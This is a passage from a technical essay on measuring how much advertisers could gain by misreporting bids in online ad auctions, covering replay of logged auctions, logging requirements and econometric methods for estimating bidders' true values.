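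An auction can thus score perfectly on Ψ_v while giving every winner a reason to misreport. Whether that matters depends on how much the bidder cares about saving money. Fadaei and Bichler (2016), in *Truthfulness with Value-Maximizing Bidders*, study bidders who don't care about saving money as long as the price is within their limit. One of their examples is a national telecoms company's bidding team in a spectrum auction. The company's multinational parent sets an allowance for each package of licences, and the team treats the allowance as money already spent.

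For a bidder like that, only Ψ_v matters. Wilkens, Cavallo and colleagues (2016) point out in *Mechanism Design for Value Maximizers* how much this changes the choice of auction. With a single item for sale, a first-price auction suits Fadaei and Bichler's bidders. If bidders prefer a lower price even when only choosing between outcomes of equal value, the seller needs a second-price auction to make them report truthfully.

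Liu and colleagues' value maximizers do have this preference, so measuring their regret requires Ψ_p as well as Ψ_v. Without Ψ_p, a result of Ψ_v = 0 does not rule out a first-price auction.

### Dividing by zero

A loser gets no clicks, so the denominator in Ψ_v is zero. The fraction is 0/0 if the loser couldn't have won an acceptable slot, as with C, and the percentage increase is infinite if it could have. Ψ_p has the same problem, because a loser pays nothing.

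Treating 0/0 as zero is sensible, but the infinite case needs separate treatment. An advertiser whose honest bid shuts it out of a slot it could afford has a serious complaint, and recording a zero would hide it. Suppose a faulty pricing program would have sold C the second slot at 3 if C had bid 9. C would have gone from no clicks to 0.07 per page view. It is clearest to count such losers and report their gains in clicks per page view.

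Counting losers as zeros also lowers the average considerably. The Taobao auctions that Zhu and colleagues used had about 30 candidates for three slots, so the average over all candidates is about a tenth of the average over winners.

Some winners also pay nothing. Without C or a reserve price, B would get the second slot for free under both GSP and VCG. Its term in Ψ_p would then be 0/0, and zero is the right value here because B can't reduce a payment that is already zero.

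Zhu and colleagues divide regret on utility by honest utility. In a first-price auction, where regret most needs measuring, every honest winner has zero utility, so this ratio is undefined. When honest utility is tiny but not zero, a trivial gain can produce an enormous percentage. For first-price auctions, it is safer to leave regret on utility in money or divide it by the value of the slot won.

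### Ties, and gains that no bid quite reaches

The table has "approaches" for the first-price auction because A can't be sure of the first slot with a bid of exactly 8, which ties with B. A must bid more than 8, and for any such bid there is a slightly lower one that also works. The maximum in the formula therefore does not exist, and 20% is the limit that the cuts approach.

Real auctions have a smallest unit of money, so this rarely matters in practice. With bid steps of 0.01, A's lowest safe bid is 8.01, which cuts its payment by 19.9%. B bids 4.01 and cuts its payment by just under 49.9%. Stating the step is still useful, particularly when comparing a calculated limit with the result of a search over a coarse set of bids.

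When a bidder loses a tie but could have had the better slot at exactly m, its Ψ_v depends on whether a price equal to m is allowed. Liu and colleagues require the price to be below m, while Wilkens and colleagues let a value maximizer pay exactly m. If B's limit were 10, the same as A's, and B lost the tie under GSP, its regret on value would be 42.9% under Wilkens and colleagues' condition and zero under Liu and colleagues'.

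The strict condition is odd in a first-price auction because an honest winner pays exactly m, which would mean A has bought a slot at a price it doesn't accept. Changing the condition to "at most m" gives the same Ψ_v, because the honest outcome has zero extra clicks compared with itself and every better slot costs more than m. But "at most m" better describes what bidders want. Under the strict condition, slightly lowering an honest first-price bid would turn an unacceptable purchase into an acceptable one, and neither percentage would reflect the change.

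Liu and colleagues break ties at random, which can produce measured regret where there is none. Suppose A and B both bid 10 under VCG. B loses the draw when the analyst computes the honest outcome, then wins it when the analyst reruns the auction with the same bid. The first slot costs 5.8, so the calculation shows a 42.9% gain from misreporting, even though B's bid did not change. Using the same random draw in both runs prevents this.

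When chance plays a larger part, the analyst can average the outcomes for each bid before looking for the best bid. *Diffusion-Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* does this with five trials for an auction that generates its allocation at random. With so few trials the averages are noisy, and picking the highest of them tends to overstate the gain.

### Why the two percentages don't add up

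A value maximizer doesn't trade value against payment, so adding Ψ_v and Ψ_p into a single score would misrepresent its preferences. Wilkens, Cavallo and colleagues give the example of a value maximizer that would choose an outcome worth $1,000 at a price of $999 over an outcome worth $999 for free. It prefers a 0.1% increase in value to a 100% cut in payment, but adding the two percentages would rank the outcomes in the opposite order.

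A bidder may also need different misreports to achieve the two gains. In an auction that charges the average of the VCG price and the winner's own bid, an honest B gets the second slot at (4 + 8) / 2 = 6. By bidding just over 10, B can take the first slot and get 42.9% more clicks at about (5.8 + 10) / 2 = 7.9, still below its limit. If it bids just over 4 instead, it can keep the second slot at about 4, which cuts its payment by 33.3%.

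B cannot achieve the sum, 76.2%, because it has to bid either above 10 or close to 4. A value maximizer would choose the extra clicks, even though its payment would rise from 0.42 to 0.79 per page view.

Reporting the pair (Ψ_v, Ψ_p), as Liu and colleagues do, avoids the problem. If a ranking is necessary, comparing auctions on Ψ_v first and using Ψ_p only to break ties would follow the bidder's priorities, but small errors in Ψ_v could easily change the ranking.

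### Gains that neither percentage counts

An advertiser can gain by giving up a few clicks for a much lower price. In the earlier example with slots of 200 and 199 clicks an hour, the top advertiser under GSP could halve its price per click by giving up one click an hour. The percentages for regret on value and on payment are both zero here because a value maximizer, by definition, would not give up a click for a lower price, though many real advertisers probably would.

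If both slots instead have 200 clicks, even a strict value maximizer would prefer the second, because it gives the same value at a lower price. GSP is therefore not truthful for value maximizers here. Ψ_p misses the gain because the misreport wins a different slot, and Ψ_v misses it because the misreport wins no extra clicks. Replacing the condition kᵢ′ = kᵢ with β(kᵢ′) = β(kᵢ) would let Ψ_p detect the gain.

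More seriously, both percentages miss the gain from a misreport that lets a bidder avoid a price above its limit. Suppose an error makes the platform charge A 11 per click for the first slot, regardless of A's winning bid. A's limit is 10, so it would be better off bidding 6 and taking the second slot at 4. Wilkens, Cavallo and colleagues' full definition covers this case, because a value maximizer prefers any outcome with a lower price once the price exceeds its limit. But Ψ_v counts only the lost clicks, and Ψ_p excludes the misreport because the slot changes. Regret on utility includes the gain, which is 0.42 − (−0.10) = 0.52.

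The overcharge is worth reporting separately. In their work on payment rules, Dütting and colleagues record how far an honest bidder's surplus falls below zero, which for A is 0.10 per page view. They needed this figure because their program sometimes learned prices higher than honest bidders had said they would pay. Other designs rule this out. Zhu and colleagues' auction sets each price as a fraction of the winner's bid, and *A Joint Auction Framework with Externalities and Adaptation* also builds the limit into its structure. An analyst checking one of these designs could skip the extra figure if confident that the code matches the design.

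Lastly, β(k) treats the click rate as a property of the slot, when it can also depend on the other ads on the page. Zhu and colleagues found that on Taobao the predicted click rate of an ad doesn't always rise as the ad moves up. Moving to a higher slot can therefore lose clicks, but Ψ_v would count it as a gain. A misreport might also get an advertiser more clicks in the same slot by giving it weaker neighbours, and Ψ_v would show no change. Zhu and colleagues' utility formula instead uses the click rate predicted for the whole arrangement of ads. Ψ_v can do the same if the platform has a model that predicts clicks for arrangements it never showed.

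## Rerunning logged auctions with a changed bid

To compute any of these regrets, an analyst has to know what a different bid would have won and at what price. The platform has the auction code and all the bids, so it can find out by rerunning the recorded auction with one bid changed.

### The replay, step by step

Bayir, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Genie*, describe a replay system at Microsoft's search engine Bing. Its main job is to predict the effects of new auction settings, but it can also change bids, and the steps for measuring regret are much the same:

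1. Draw a random sample of page requests, including those where nobody clicked.
2. Restore the inputs as they stood at the time, meaning every bid, every feature of the ads and the user, and every setting.
3. Run the auction with nothing changed and check the slots and prices against the record.
4. Change one bidder's bid.
5. Run the auction again, starting from the first point at which the bid has any effect, to get the new ranking, slots and prices.
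6. Store the difference in the bidder's clicks and payment, then put the original bid back and try the next one.

In the GSP auction between A, B and C, step 3 should return A in the first slot at 8 per click and B in the second at 4. When the analyst lowers A's bid to 6, A gets 0.03 fewer clicks per page view and its payment falls from 0.80 to 0.28. The analyst stores both changes, which together give the 0.22 gain in surplus calculated earlier. This assumes that A's recorded bid was honest.

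The difference in step 6 should be between two replayed outcomes, one with the original bid and one with the changed bid. If the analyst compares the new outcome with the logged one instead, any mismatch between the offline and live systems will look like an effect of the changed bid.

On three kinds of Bing traffic in January 2018, more than 99% of requests had usable logs, and more than 99% of those replayed correctly. That is accurate enough for forecasting revenue but may not be for measuring a small regret. If 1% of auctions replayed wrongly and each showed a false saving of 10%, these errors alone would produce an average regret on payment of 0.1%, more than the 0.042% that Liu and colleagues measured in one of their tests. The safest approach is to leave out auctions that fail step 3 and report how many there were, since they may be unusual in other ways.

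Bayir and colleagues keep the live and offline systems consistent by putting the auction logic in libraries that both share. Developers must add each change behind a switch rather than edit the old logic, so that old logs can still be rerun with the old rules.

Sampling is necessary because the number of reruns grows quickly, with one for each changed bid by each bidder in each request. Liu and colleagues tested 1,000 page requests with 100 changed bids per bidder. Zhang and colleagues report an average of 400 candidate ads per request for their own auction service on Taobao. If Liu and colleagues' requests had that many ads, their test would have required 40 million reruns.

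### What the log has to contain

| Field | What the replay needs it for |
|---|---|
| All bids, including losing ones | Finding the new rank and price |
| Reserve prices | Finding the lowest winning bid when rivals are weak |
| Ads filtered out before the final ranking, with their scores | Finding whether the changed bid gets an ad through the filter |
| Features and predicted click rates at the time | Computing the ranking scores |
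| Versions of the code, settings and model | Applying the rules then in force |
| Random seeds or draws | Giving both runs the same luck |
| Rules applied after the ranking | Finding which ads actually appeared |
| Final slots and prices | Checking the unchanged replay |

The model version is easy to overlook. Zhang and colleagues update their ranking model every 15 minutes, so one day's log can include auctions ranked by 96 versions.

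Logging losing bids matters most in a first-price auction. Under GSP, B's price of 4 shows what C bid even if the log omits it. In a first-price auction, B pays its own bid of 8, and the winners' records don't show that C bid 4. In a replay without C, B could have kept its slot for almost nothing, so its saving would appear to be nearly 100% instead of nearly 50%. A missing reserve price overstates the saving in the same way.

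Auctions are harder to rerun when the candidate ads have been filtered. Large platforms can't run their best models on every ad, so a first stage that needs less compute picks a shortlist and a second stage ranks it. *On Designing a Two-stage Auction for Online Advertising* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a widely used version in which the first stage ranks ads by bid times a rough estimate of the click rate. A changed bid can therefore move an ad on or off the shortlist.

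Sun, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LERA*, design a two-stage auction for ads in chatbot answers, and work out its critical price. Let s₁ and s₂ be the winner's relevance scores in the two stages. Let T₁ be the best first-stage score among the ads that missed the shortlist, and T₂ the second-best final score. Both T₁ and T₂ already include the bids. The winner pays

p = max(T₁/s₁, T₂/s₂).

Suppose an ad needs a bid of 6 to reach the shortlist and a bid of 4 to win once shortlisted, so its critical price is 6. A log of the shortlist alone would give a critical price of 4, and step 3 would reveal the error because the recorded price is 6.

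The error is invisible if the platform charges only the second-stage price. Wang and colleagues use GSP prices in the second stage and require only that a higher bid never hurts an ad's chance of passing the first. They consider this enough to make the auction truthful for value maximizers, but here the price would be 4 while the critical price is 6. An advertiser with a limit of 5 would miss the shortlist if it bid honestly, but could win the slot at 4 by bidding 7. The shortlist log omits this advertiser, so a replay would understate regret on value. It could also overstate regret on utility, because a low bid might appear to win a cheap lower slot when the first stage would have dropped the ad.

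This problem doesn't arise if the filter ignores bids or if the auction has a single stage. *EGA-V1* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a single-stage auction, built for the Chinese platform Meituan, that considers up to 100,000 ads in one model.

Estimates of regret tend to be too high when the log omits the auction's random draws, and random tie-breaks can have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, add random noise to the scores in a separate share of live traffic to help train their model. An analyst without a record of that noise should exclude that traffic. A simple test is to replay the honest bid several times, because any gain one replay shows over another is due to chance.

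The log may also omit steps that come after the ranking. Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond IPS* that large ad systems often fail to log operations such as caching and audience targeting. A replay may then award a slot that a later rule would have taken away.

### What else moves with the bid

Step 4 changes only the bid, but other inputs to the auction may depend on that bid. The analyst has to decide whether to keep those inputs at their recorded values or recompute them, and in some auctions this choice determines the result before the rerun.

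Liu and colleagues' neural auction is one of them. Each ad has a bid b and other features x. A small neural network called a set encoder summarizes the features of the rival ads, without using anybody's bid, and adds the summary to x to give x′. A second network computes the ranking score:

r(b) = min over q of max over z of (e^(w_qz) · b + w′_qz · x′ + α_qz).

The weights w and w′ and the constants α are learned in training. For a given ad, the formula describes 5 groups (indexed by q) of 20 straight lines (indexed by z). The network takes the highest line in each group and then the lowest of the five results. Every line slopes upward because e^(w_qz) is positive, so a higher bid always gives a higher score.

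The price is the bid at which the winner's score would equal s, the score of the ad just below. To reach s, at least one line in every group has to reach it, which gives

p = max over q of min over z of e^(−w_qz) · (s − w′_qz · x′ − α_qz).

Liu and colleagues' printed formula swaps q and z, which can give a different price. For example, if there are two groups and each consists of the lines b + 4 and b, the score is b + 4, so reaching a score of 10 takes a bid of 6, but the printed formula gives a price of 10. In other cases its price is too low, which would let some bidders gain by overbidding. This is probably only a misprint, since Liu and colleagues measured no regret on value.

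If x′ is frozen for every ad and only one bid changes, the rivals' scores stay the same, so a higher bid never wins a worse slot. The price p is exactly the critical price, and its formula does not include b. Any auction that meets these two conditions has zero regret on both value and payment. Because this holds by design for any data, a frozen replay can only reveal a fault in the code.

Liu and colleagues were worried that a bid could affect the ad's score through x as well as through b, because some of the features in x are engineered from domain knowledge and may depend on the bids in complicated ways. They don't name these features, but an ad's recent average price is a plausible example. The bid could also affect the rivals' scores, including the one that sets the price, because the set encoder feeds each ad's features into its rivals' summaries. They wrote that this effect looked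 quite small in their data, and ran the regret test to investigate it.

Liu and colleagues don't state which features their test recomputed. Regret on value was zero for all four of the objectives they trained the auction on, but regret on payment ranged from 0.028% to 0.118%. (For a comparable first-price auction, it was between 13.3% and 21.6%.) A fully frozen replay with exact sorting would have given zero regret on payment, apart from rounding, so something besides the direct input must have changed. Given the purpose of the test, it was most likely some of the engineered features. Another possible explanation is the approximate sorting used in training, which blends the prices of several ads. Liu and colleagues turn this off for live auctions but don't state whether they did so for the test.

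The figures are therefore reasonable evidence that the indirect effect is small for the recomputed features, whichever those were. They can't rule out a larger effect through the features that stayed frozen.

The replay can be run twice, once with features frozen at their logged values and once with features recomputed for the changed bid. The frozen run should give zero regret, and if it does, any regret in the second run comes from the recomputed features. Which features to recompute depends on the misreport being tested. An ad's average price over the past week hardly changes after a single low bid, but it does change if the bidder regularly bids low.

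Zhang and colleagues' earlier design, Deep GSP, behaves differently even when all the other features stay frozen. Its score is r = b · π(b, x), where a neural network computes the multiplier π. Finding the exact critical price would take many runs of the network, too slow for a live auction, so the platform charges

p = s / π(b, x).

This treats π as a constant, although π depends on the bidder's own bid. Suppose s is 8, and π is 1 at a bid of 10 and 1.05 at a bid of 12. Raising the bid from 10 to 12 then cuts the price from 8 to 7.62 for the same slot. A frozen replay captures this price drop only if it reruns the network with the new bid instead of reusing the recorded π.

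Zhang and colleagues compared their prices offline with exact prices found by binary search. The average ratio of the two was between 0.988 and 1.009, depending on the objective, but overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in an average. They also varied the bids while keeping all other features fixed, and found rank correlations between bid and score of 0.960 to 0.991, where 1 would mean that the score always rose with the bid. The decreases in score that they saw were at bids far from those advertisers had made. A replay that tries extreme bids may therefore find gains in a range where the model had little data to learn from.

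In Qiu and colleagues' auction, a winner pays a fraction of its own bid, and the network that sets the fraction takes only the other winners' bids as input. If the slot and the surrounding ads stay the same, a 10% lower bid therefore means a 10% lower price. This makes even a frozen replay a meaningful test of the auction. Using predicted click rates, the replay gave a regret of 2.3% of honest utility, compared with 9.4% for a conventional multi-stage system with GSP.

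### Rivals and their budgets

Shekhar and Howard (2026), in *Support-aware offline policy selection for advertising marketplaces*, use the term "fixed-bid replay" for the usual assumption that bids, participation and pacing (spreading a budget over time) stay as recorded. They used public bidding logs to study reserve prices. Their best reserve-price rule raised replayed revenue by 47.66%, and by 43.87% on logs from a later season. But the bidders in the later season had not faced the new rule either, so the second test didn't measure how they would respond to it.

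Rivals' reactions can raise or lower regret. When A lowers its bid to 6 under GSP, B moves up to the first slot and pays 6 per click, so its surplus falls from 0.28 to 0.20. B can restore its surplus to 0.28 by bidding 5 and returning to the second slot. A would then get the first slot at 5 per click, for a surplus of 0.50, compared with 0.42 in the replay. If B instead bid 5.99, it would also return to the second slot, but A would pay 5.99 per click and its surplus would be 0.401.

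If a replay shows no regret, accounting for rivals' reactions can only raise the estimate, because the bidder could always have bid honestly. Li and Tang note that even a utility maximizer with no budget or ROI target may gain by misreporting in second-price auctions if a rival has such a constraint. They consider honest bidding secure only when none of the other bidders respond to each other's bids.

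The platform can calculate how strongly rivals would have to react to cancel the gain, which is similar to how Shekhar and Howard compare reserve prices. For A to lose its whole gain of 0.22 while staying in the second slot, the price there would have to rise from 4 to about 7.14. This is unlikely, because C sets that price and won't pay more than 4. The platform can also check what an advertiser's rivals did in the days after it sharply changed its bids in the past.

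Budgets link auctions even if no bidder reacts deliberately. B's honest bid of 8 sets A's price. If B raises its bid to 9.99, both keep their slots and B's price doesn't change, so a replay of that auction shows no gain. But A now pays 0.999 per page view instead of 0.80 and runs out of money sooner, after which B gets the first slot at a price of 4. Replaying auctions one at a time understates regret when a misreport makes rivals spend faster, and tends to overstate it when a misreport makes rivals spend more slowly and so compete for longer.

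Automated bidders can widen the gap between replayed and actual results. In Alimohammadi and colleagues' example, Advertiser 1 wins a third query by reporting a budget of 10 instead of 20, and pays 10 in total for all three. In a replay that holds the rival's bids at their original level, the same three queries would cost 41.86, so the misreport would look far too expensive.

The natural check is to replay a whole day in order, tracking each campaign's spending and removing campaigns that run out of money. Heymann (2025), in *Counterfactual simulations for large scale systems with burnout variables*, explains that this scales badly because each auction depends on the ones before it. Heymann instead first estimates when each campaign will run out, so that many computers can replay different parts of the day at once with the right campaigns active in each. To check a regret estimate, a platform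 could do this for a small sample of misreports and compare the results with those of the ordinary replay. If campaigns run out at nearly the same times with and without the misreport, budgets aren't distorting the estimate much.

### Retrained models and predicted clicks

A replay normally leaves the ranking model unchanged. *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (2026), for example, keeps the model's parameters fixed throughout its audit. But on a live platform, a changed bid becomes training data, and Liu and colleagues' system can update its model with new data in less than 20 minutes. One odd bid among millions should not noticeably affect the model, but a large advertiser that always bids low might.

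This error could go in either direction, because the new model might rank the advertiser's ads lower, which would reduce its gain, or give its bid less weight, which would make low bids safer. Heymann mentions a related risk, that models trained on outcomes under one auction rule may be biased under another, and assumes the bias is negligible. The platform can test the effect of retraining by scaling one advertiser's bids throughout the training data, retraining a copy of the model, and replaying later auctions with both versions. Reserve prices set from earlier bids raise a similar problem, but live tests are better suited to measuring it.

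A replay uses click rates in two ways. It has to compute ranks and prices from the click rates that the auction predicted, however poor those predictions were. It also needs the best estimate of how often users would really have clicked on the ad in its new slot, to calculate that slot's value. The log can't supply this estimate directly if the ad never appeared there. Malmir and colleagues show that a click model trained on logs can give biased results when a replay produces combinations of ads and users that were rare in those logs.

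The error can raise or lower the estimated gain from a single misreport. But choosing the best of many misreports favours those whose clicks the model overestimates, so the regret estimate is likely to be too high overall. The error has little effect on regret on payment because the slot stays the same. For the other two measures, the analyst can calculate how wrong the predicted click rate would have to be to eliminate the gain. A's gain from moving to the second slot disappears only if its click rate there is below 0.20 / 6 = 0.033, less than half the assumed 0.07.

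To find the doubtful cases, Malmir and colleagues also train a classifier to tell recorded ad impressions from replayed ones. If the classifier rates an impression as very unlikely to have come from the log, the click model was trained on little data relevant to it. Malmir and colleagues recommend a live test instead when such impressions make up a large share of a replay.

Bayir and colleagues compared their replay with a live test of new settings at Bing. The replay predicted a 5.13% increase in ads shown in the main part of the page, and the true increase was 4.74%. It predicted a 0.07% increase in clicks, half the true increase of 0.14%, though both numbers are tiny. Logs from the week before the test gave slightly worse predictions, 5.33% and 0.04%, because users and advertisers had since changed their behaviour.

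## Estimating what bidders were truly willing to pay

Regret compares a misreport with an honest bid, but a log contains only actual bids, some of which may be misreports. The analyst therefore has to estimate each bidder's honest bid before measuring regret.

### Treating the recorded bid as honest

The easiest approach is to assume every recorded bid was honest. Liu and colleagues did this when they computed regret on value and on payment for Taobao. Their logs came from GSP auctions, which are truthful for value maximizers, so they took each advertiser's bid as its willingness to pay, m.

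Treating logged bids as true values is reasonable for an advertiser with a price cap in each auction. For a utility maximizer it is circular, because it assumes the truthful bidding we are trying to test. Such a bidder can gain by underbidding in a generalized second-price (GSP) auction and may have been doing so for months.

Suppose A values a click at 10 but has learned to bid 6, while B bids 8 and C bids 4. The log shows A in the second slot, paying 4 per click. An analyst who takes 6 as A's value calculates a surplus of (6 − 4) × 0.07 = 0.14. The first slot would cost 8 per click, which is more than 6, so A appears to have no regret. A's real regret, measured against an honest bid of 10, is the 0.22 calculated earlier.

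If a replay treats logged bids as honest, an auction looks more truthful the better its bidders are at misreporting. Suppose A's honest bid in a first-price auction would be 10, but A bids 8.01, just enough to keep the first slot ahead of B. The honest bid would have cost A about a quarter more, but a replay that treats 8.01 as honest would show no way to get the slot for less. If every winner shades its bid this well, estimated regret on value and on payment will both be close to zero.

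The analyst can also overestimate regret. If A bids 10 under GSP but values a click at 20, the analyst reports a regret of 0.22 when A's true regret is zero.

Liu and colleagues' regret on value probably doesn't depend much on this assumption, because a monotone ranking with exact critical prices gives zero regret for any m. Their figures for the comparable first-price auction are more sensitive to it. Suppose a winner could cut its payment by 13.3%, the lowest of their averages, and its recorded bid was only 60% of its true limit. If an honest bid would have won the same slot, the true saving relative to that bid is 1 − 0.6 × 0.867, or about 48%.

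### Borrowing bids from a single-slot auction

The assumption is safer if the bids come from an auction that is also truthful for utility maximizers. *Auctions Meet Bandits* (Rashid, Rafieian and Ghili, 2026) studies an Asian app store that sells one sponsored slot for each search term. The winner pays only if the user installs the app, and the price is the lowest bid that would have won. With one slot, honest bidding is best for both kinds of bidder, so the paper uses an app's average bid for a search term to estimate what an install is worth to that app.

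This could fail if bidders plan ahead. The store ranks apps by bid times a quality score, which is its current estimate of how often users will install the app. New apps start with an average score of 0.1, although the median new app has an install rate of 0.0013. A bidder with an established app might therefore lose to a new app on purpose. The store would show the new app, find that few people install it and lower its score, and the established app could then win at a lower price.

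To look for this, Rashid and colleagues jointly estimated the value of an install and the discount factor δ for the leading established app on each search term. The discount factor is the weight the app gives to profit in the next auction relative to profit in this one. For each recorded decision, they simulated what would have followed if the app had lost instead of winning, or won instead of losing. They then chose the value and δ that left the least to gain from such switches. The estimate of δ was zero for 93.6% of the apps and above 0.9 for 3.7%.

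This is good evidence that few apps lose on purpose, but weaker evidence that they ignore the future. Rashid and colleagues roughly estimate that losing on purpose benefits an app only if its δ is above about 0.98, or 0.95 when the runner-up is a new app. An app with a δ of 0.9 should therefore bid almost the same as one with a δ of 0. A patient app might also bid honestly because it can't see its rival's score.

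Researchers can use the estimated values to predict regret under a different auction rule, but not to test whether the app store's own auction is truthful, because Rashid and colleagues assumed honest bidding to obtain them.

### Working back from first-price bids

Bidders in a first-price auction normally bid less than their value, but an analyst can estimate the value that would have made each bid the best one. Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2000) showed in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First-price Auctions* that this requires only the bids and the number of bidders, with no assumption about the shape of the distribution of values. They did assume that each bidder knows its own value and that the values are independent.

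Suppose n bidders compete for one item. Let G(b) be the share of bids below b, and g(b) the density of bids around b. A bidder with value v who bids b beats all n − 1 rivals with probability G(b)ⁿ⁻¹, so its expected surplus is

(v − b) · G(b)ⁿ⁻¹.

At the best bid, raising b slightly gains as much from winning more often as it loses from paying more. Setting the derivative to zero gives

v = b + G(b) / ((n − 1) · g(b)).

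The second term is how much the bidder shaded its bid. *Structural Models of Auctions* explains that this amount is large where bids are sparse and shrinks as the number of bidders grows. The analyst estimates G and g from the logged bids, then applies the formula to each bid.

Suppose there are three bidders and bids are spread evenly between 0 and 6. Then G(b) = b/6 and g(b) = 1/6, so the formula becomes v = b + b/2 = 1.5b. A bidder who bid 5 has an estimated value of 7.5. If the highest rival bid was 4, the bidder could have won by paying just over 4 instead of the 7.5 it would have paid by bidding honestly, so its regret on payment approaches 46.7%. Treating the bid of 5 as the bidder's true value would give only 20%.

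The estimated value and the regret depend heavily on the number of bidders. With two bidders and the same spread of bids, the estimated value is 10 and the regret on payment approaches 60%. A log that omits some losing bidders would therefore distort the estimated values as well as the replay.

An analyst who assumes that bidders shade their bids optimally can't discover that they were honest. If the bidder's value really was 5, the formula would still give 7.5 and more than double its regret. Regret can be above zero even under this assumption, because it compares the best misreport with an honest bid.

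### Assuming that bidders learn from experience

Some advertisers change their bids several times an hour, so each bid is unlikely to be the best response to a settled market. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) make the weaker assumption that, over many auctions, a bidder does nearly as well as it would have done by always making the best single bid. They call the difference regret, as in online learning. "Shortfall" is a clearer name here, because the comparison is with the bids the advertiser actually made, which need not be honest.

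For each alternative bid b′, the analyst replays the auctions with b′ in place of all the bidder's own bids. Let ΔP(b′) be the resulting change in average clicks per page view, and ΔC(b′) the change in average payment. A value v is consistent with a shortfall of at most ε if

v · ΔP(b′) ≤ ΔC(b′) + ε for every b′.

No fixed bid would have brought extra clicks worth more than their cost plus ε. Alternative bids that bring more clicks set an upper limit on v, the value per click, and those that bring fewer set a lower limit.

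Suppose A bids 6 in every GSP auction, and its rivals always bid 8 and 4. If A had bid 9, it would have received 0.03 more clicks per page view and paid 0.52 more, so v is at most 0.52 / 0.03 = 17.3. If A had bid 3, it would have lost 0.07 clicks and saved 0.28, so v is at least 4. Any value between 4 and 17.3 is therefore consistent with no shortfall. Allowing a shortfall of 0.03 widens the range to between 3.6 and 18.3. The range is usually narrower in real logs, where rivals' bids vary and more of the alternative bids would have changed the outcome.

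*Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017) points out that this method leaves a range of values, whereas equilibrium methods normally give a single one. To get a single estimate, the analyst can choose the value with the smallest shortfall, as *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) does. Nekipelov and colleagues do something similar but measure the shortfall as a percentage of the surplus from the best fixed bid.

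Nekipelov and colleagues applied this method to a week of data from nine Bing advertisers who changed their bids often. The advertisers bid about 60% of their estimated value on average. For about 30% of the ads, the smallest shortfall was practically zero or negative. A negative shortfall is possible because a well-timed series of bids can beat any fixed bid. For the other ads, the shortfall was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40%. They suggest that the advertisers were still learning how to bid for those ads. The method assumes that a click's value stayed the same all week, so a change in value could look like poor bidding.

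Even this weaker assumption can hide the regret an analyst is looking for. Suppose A bids its true value of 10 and hasn't noticed that it would gain by bidding 6. Since the extra clicks in the first slot cost 17.3 each, an analyst who allows no shortfall concludes that A values a click at 17.3 or more and therefore has no regret. The true value of 10 is consistent with A's bids only if the analyst allows a shortfall of at least 0.22, which equals A's regret.

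### How accurate the estimates are

The Bing data can't show whether the estimated values were right, because the advertisers' true values are unknown. Nisan and Noti (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, tested the method on data from an experiment in which they had set each player's value. The experiment had 120 players in 24 groups of five. Each group took part in 1,500 auctions, one per second for 25 minutes, and players could change their bids at any time. Every auction sold five slots, with click rates from 2% to 38%, and each player had a randomly assigned value of 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins per click.

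Half the groups played under GSP and half under VCG. Within each half, some groups knew their values and others had to work them out from their earnings. Nisan and Noti estimated the values from the last 750 auctions, when the players had already had time to learn.

| Auction | How the value was estimated | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | Smallest shortfall | 23.4% |
| VCG | Average bid | 23.4% |
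| GSP | Smallest shortfall | 25.5% |
| GSP | Value that makes the average bid a best response | 28.9% |
| GSP | Value implied by the equilibrium with VCG prices | 30.6% |

The typical error is the root mean square of the percentage errors, which gives extra weight to large ones. Only the difference between 25.5% and 30.6% was statistically significant. So the learning method did at least as well as the others while assuming less.

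Treating bids as true values is risky even in a truthful auction, since the average bid in the VCG results still missed the true value by about 23%. Advertising software may well bid more accurately than people who have practised for less than half an hour.

The errors were also systematic, so averaging over more bidders doesn't remove them. Players with low values tended to overbid, perhaps because bidding sensibly meant almost always getting the worst slots. In the second half of the game, players with the lowest value lost more than half the surplus they could have earned with the best fixed bid, while those with the highest value lost less than 6%. Under GSP, the learning method overestimated the lowest value by 37% on average.

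Nisan and Noti improved the estimates by averaging over all possible values, giving more weight to those with a smaller shortfall. Dividing the estimates by the average bias for each rank also helped, but calculating that bias required the true values, which a platform doesn't have.

### Testing whether any plausible value fits

An analyst can sometimes draw a conclusion without estimating bidders' values. In *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022) ask how many of the recorded bids could have been optimal for any plausible costs. They study Japanese public works contracts, where the lowest bidder wins and is paid its bid. A firm's cost in these auctions corresponds to a bidder's value in an ad auction.

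In these auctions, losing bids close to the winning bid were surprisingly rare. Chassang and Kawai (2025), in *Collusion in Public Procurement*, explain that winners could therefore have asked for more money without much risk of losing the contract.

Suppose 25% of bids win, and 24.9% would still have won if the firm had raised its bid by 2%. For bids of equal size, income would rise by about 1.6%, and costs could only fall because the firms would have slightly fewer contracts to carry out. No level of costs can explain why they didn't all bid more. Let D₀ be the share of bids that won and D₁ the share that would have won after an increase of ρ. Ignoring sampling error and allowing any profit margin, the share of bids that could have been competitive is at most

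1 − (D₁ · (1 + ρ) − D₀) / ρ.

In this example, at most 80.1% of the bids were competitive, so at least 19.9% were not. Setting an upper limit on plausible profit margins makes the test stricter.

Testing increases and decreases together can reveal more than testing each alone. A firm that doesn't raise its bid must have a low cost, since it would have a large profit to lose, while one that doesn't cut its bid must have a high cost, since winning more contracts would bring little profit. In an example from the *Supplement to “Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions”* (2022), 25% of bids win and 65% would have won after a cut of 1.5%. At least 25% of the bids must have the lowest plausible cost to explain why firms didn't raise their bids, and about 78% must have the highest to explain why they didn't cut them. These shares add up to more than 100%, so some bids cannot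 have been competitive.

The same idea works for an ad auction if the platform has outside evidence about values. Under GSP, A wins the first slot with a bid of 10, which is optimal for a utility maximizer only if its value is at least 17.3. Suppose sales records show that a click can't be worth more than 12 to A. If A also didn't bid above its value, that value lies between 10 and 12, and A's regret on utility is between 0.16 and 0.22, which the learning method would have hidden.

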